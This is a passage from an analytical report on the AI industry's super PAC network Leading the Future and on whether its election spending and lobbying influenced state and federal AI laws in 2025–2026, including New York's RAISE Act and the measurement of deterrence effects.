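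But Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to weaken it. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Other changes brought the law closer to California's. Technology companies had lobbied for a milder law, so this was a partial win for the industry. The super PAC is hard to credit for it, because companies were also lobbying in the ordinary way and Hochul could use California's law as a ready-made compromise. But she was up for reelection in 2026 and had her own reasons not to antagonize a well-funded industry.

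In Utah, the documented pressure came from the White House. Axios reported that early in 2026 the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, to drop his bill requiring transparency from AI companies, one of the first targets in its campaign against state AI regulation. Even if that pressure stopped the bill, it would not show that election spending had any effect, because a president can influence legislators of his own party without a super PAC.

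Fiefia kept campaigning on the issue and attacked money from AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs". On June 23, the day Bores lost in New York, Fiefia won his primary for the Utah state Senate, which Axios described as winning election. He said he would keep working on AI policy in the Senate, where he would have "a larger opportunity" to do so.

Fiefia's win shows that a Republican could defy both the White House and the AI industry and still be nominated in a conservative state, but not that attacking AI money won him votes. Another Utah result the same day is evidence against that. Karianne Lisonbee, a state legislator, challenged Congressman Blake Moore and tried to make his position on a proposed data center a central issue. Moore, who did not oppose the project outright, won.

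### The White House and the network

The network shared the White House's policy on state AI laws, but its launch angered Trump's staff. In October 2025, a White House official told NBC News that a group run by "Schumer acolytes" would not have the president's blessing. The phrase referred to Josh Vlasto's past work for the Democratic Senate leader. The official warned donors to "think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world" and said the White House was watching who was involved.

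White House officials objected to the network's support for Democrats, who needed only three more seats to take the House and could then investigate the administration. Leading the Future had not consulted the White House before its launch, and officials felt that Trump had already done a great deal for the technology industry.

Andreessen Horowitz, the network's largest donor, gave its second $25 million in February 2026, four months after the warning. The network kept supporting Democrats, but most of its money went to Republicans. The candidate it spent the most to support was Darline Graham, whom Trump had recommended for her Senate seat. The warning may have influenced that balance, or the network may have found more Republicans than Democrats who agreed with it.

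People close to the administration also have their own group, Innovation Council Action, which says it wants to remove red tape for American AI. Its public leader is Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff. In *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, Hashim (2026) found from a company filing that two of the group's three directors are senior executives at the investment firm of David Sacks, the president's AI adviser. The third appears to be a consultant who manages Vice President JD Vance's donor relations.

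These links suggest that some of Trump's allies wanted a pro-AI group they could trust, though their reasons for starting it aren't in the filing. If Vance runs for president in 2028, Republican donors who want light AI regulation could choose a group with close ties to him over one that also funds Democrats.

### How candidates and lawmakers responded

Bores was the first to use the network's hostility to help his campaign. In November, Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores had been nowhere near the front of the field, seemed almost flattered by the attention, and was getting a "nice boost" from being the industry's first enemy. His later defeat makes his example less encouraging for other candidates, though the winner, Micah Lasher, supported the same law.

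Advocacy groups also tried to make the network's support embarrassing. The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Midterms, The OpenAI Serial Liar Problem* describes how the group and 13 other organizations asked five Democratic members of Congress to disavow Leading the Future's endorsement. The five were Yvette Clarke, Josh Gottheimer, Jimmy Gomez, Sam Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam. The appeal shows that critics saw the endorsement as a weakness in Democratic politics. It doesn't show whether the members agreed, and an incumbent in a safe seat has little to lose by staying silent.

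Senator Bernie Sanders told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he opposed the industry's election spending when the two met in Washington, Fortune (2026) reported. Sanders also wanted the public to own half of the AI industry, so he was never likely to give in to the network. Lawmakers who had not yet taken a position would be a better test of whether the money intimidated anyone.

### What the donors and executives concluded

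In an October 2026 interview with Politico, translated into Russian in InoSMI's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), Altman said that AI companies' spending on politicians in the midterms was clearly not working. He did not expect political money to improve people's opinion of AI. He thought the industry had to solve the problems that actually worried people, and that many in it did not understand the situation at all.

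Altman is not among Leading the Future's reported donors. His criticism of the super PAC was partly a statement about OpenAI's own position, because the company had spent months trying to separate itself from the group, which its president had helped fund. In the same interview, Altman distanced himself from the Silicon Valley investors who were spending heavily to block strict rules, including through the network.

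Altman also judged the spending by whether it had made AI more popular, which was not the network's own test. The spending failed by his measure, but it may still have affected legislation. A super PAC can influence Congress without improving its industry's reputation, as Fairshake set out to do.

InoSMI reports that OpenAI's lobbyists were also increasingly following Anthropic's lead in supporting new safety requirements at every level of government. Altman praised a safety agreement that Trump and technology executives had signed the week before. The agreement was only morally binding, and Altman said he would welcome something stronger. He shared the concern that the White House and company leaders were making rules without Congress or the public.

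The network's actual donors judged it less explicitly. Greg Brockman had stopped giving, and Ronald Conway reportedly regretted his gift. Andreessen and Horowitz made their last reported contribution in February, before any of the network's candidates had faced voters, so it doesn't show what they thought of the results.

Leading the Future does not appear to have announced a plan for the $20 million or more it had left, or a budget for 2028. The network could spend the money on early advertising in the 2028 primaries or keep it as a visible reserve while the new Congress debates AI.

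The industry also has influence through lobbying, which does not depend on that reserve. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, according to figures from the watchdog Issue One reported by Michigan Public. That is more than the network spent on advertising for and against candidates in the whole election cycle. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, nearly twice as much as a year earlier.

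### Whether the money passed laws

No federal preemption law passed in the network's first 16 months, so it did not achieve its main legislative goal. Most of the new candidates it supported had no chance to help, because those who won in November can't vote in Congress until they take office in January 2027.

The network's closest connection to a preemption bill is through Obernolte, whom it spent about $259,000 supporting, according to Sledge's tally. Roberts's description of the network's strategy suggests that it more likely supported him because of his views than to pay for the June draft. He had defended the ban on state AI rules in spring 2025, before Leading the Future existed.

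The 2027 votes will be a better test. Even if 80 percent of the members the network supported voted for a preemption bill on the House floor, compared with 50 percent of all members, that would not show that the money changed any votes, because the network picked candidates who already agreed with it. Researchers would need to compare those members with others who had the same party, district type and earlier statements on AI but received no support. Members who changed their position after receiving support would be the most informative.

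Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, is more confident, and told The Texas Tribune that AI super PAC money would "absolutely" influence Congress's decisions, citing his own research on political money. That research makes such influence more plausible, but it can't show what this network achieved in a Congress that passed no major AI law.

### Whether the money blocked laws

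Congress also did not pass the strict AI rules that the network opposed. Members had introduced hundreds of AI bills since January 2025, and The Texas Tribune reported in March 2026 that all of them had stalled.

Neither conclusion follows, because most bills in Congress fail whether or not anyone spends money against them. The Texas Tribune found that Republican leaders had shown no interest in regulating AI at the federal level. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Michigan Public that Congress was still arguing about whether to spend much time on the subject. These obstacles would have stopped a strict federal law even without Leading the Future.

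The states are a fairer test of the network's influence because some of them were ready to pass AI laws. The network failed to stop the AI safety laws in New York and California. New York's weaker penalties are the best evidence that the industry's influence blocked something, but the record does not show how much of that was due to the super PAC and how much to lobbying.

If the network had aimed to prevent such laws, its later endorsement of the RAISE Act amounts to admitting that it failed, at least in New York. The network could reply that it wanted the same protections in one national law, but its campaign against Bores would still be hard to explain.

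### Whether fear kept bills from being introduced

The most serious claim about the network is that fear of its money made politicians avoid the subject of AI. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center told The Texas Tribune that policymakers "may be afraid of making them angry". Molly White told Michigan Public that super PACs would use their victories as "sort of a threat towards other candidates". Campaign Legal Center argues that election spending can affect which proposals officials support once in office.

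These are predictions from people who study or oppose political money. An account from a lawmaker who had dropped a bill out of fear would be much stronger evidence, but admitting that would look weak and might invite more threats. Politicians who resisted the pressure, such as Fiefia, benefit from talking about it. Public statements will therefore make defiance look more common than it is.

The public record has the same gap, because legislatures publish the bills that members introduce but not the ideas they abandon. Members of Congress introduced dozens of AI bills, so fear did not silence everyone. But we can't tell from that number how many more they would have introduced without the network, especially since rising public concern about AI should have increased the number of bills that year anyway.

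Fear could also lead legislators to weaken a bill without abandoning it. A legislator might remove a fine or exempt smaller companies before introducing the bill, and the public would see only the final text. Even if an earlier draft became public, the legislator might instead have made the changes because the industry had good arguments or the bill needed more votes.

Some records could help show whether the super PAC influenced lawmakers. Legislative drafting offices keep requests for bills that members never introduced, but these are usually confidential. Emails obtained under state public-records laws could show staff discussing the super PAC. Comparing candidates' answers to Leading the Future's questionnaire with their earlier statements could show who had changed position. Public lists of cosponsors could show whether members withdrew from AI bills after the attacks on Bores began.

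A comparison between legislators could give a rough estimate of the effect. State legislators who plan to run for Congress have more to fear from a federal super PAC than colleagues who don't. Suppose the first group introduced 40 AI bills in the year before the attacks on Bores and 28 in the year after, while the second group introduced 40 and then 36:

(40 − 28) − (40 − 36) = 8

The first group's output fell by eight more bills than the second group's. Fear might explain the difference, but candidates for Congress also have less time for state legislation, so researchers would need to compare this drop with any drop in bills on other subjects. Trump's executive order would distort the comparison between the groups less, because both faced the threat of lawsuits and lost grants.
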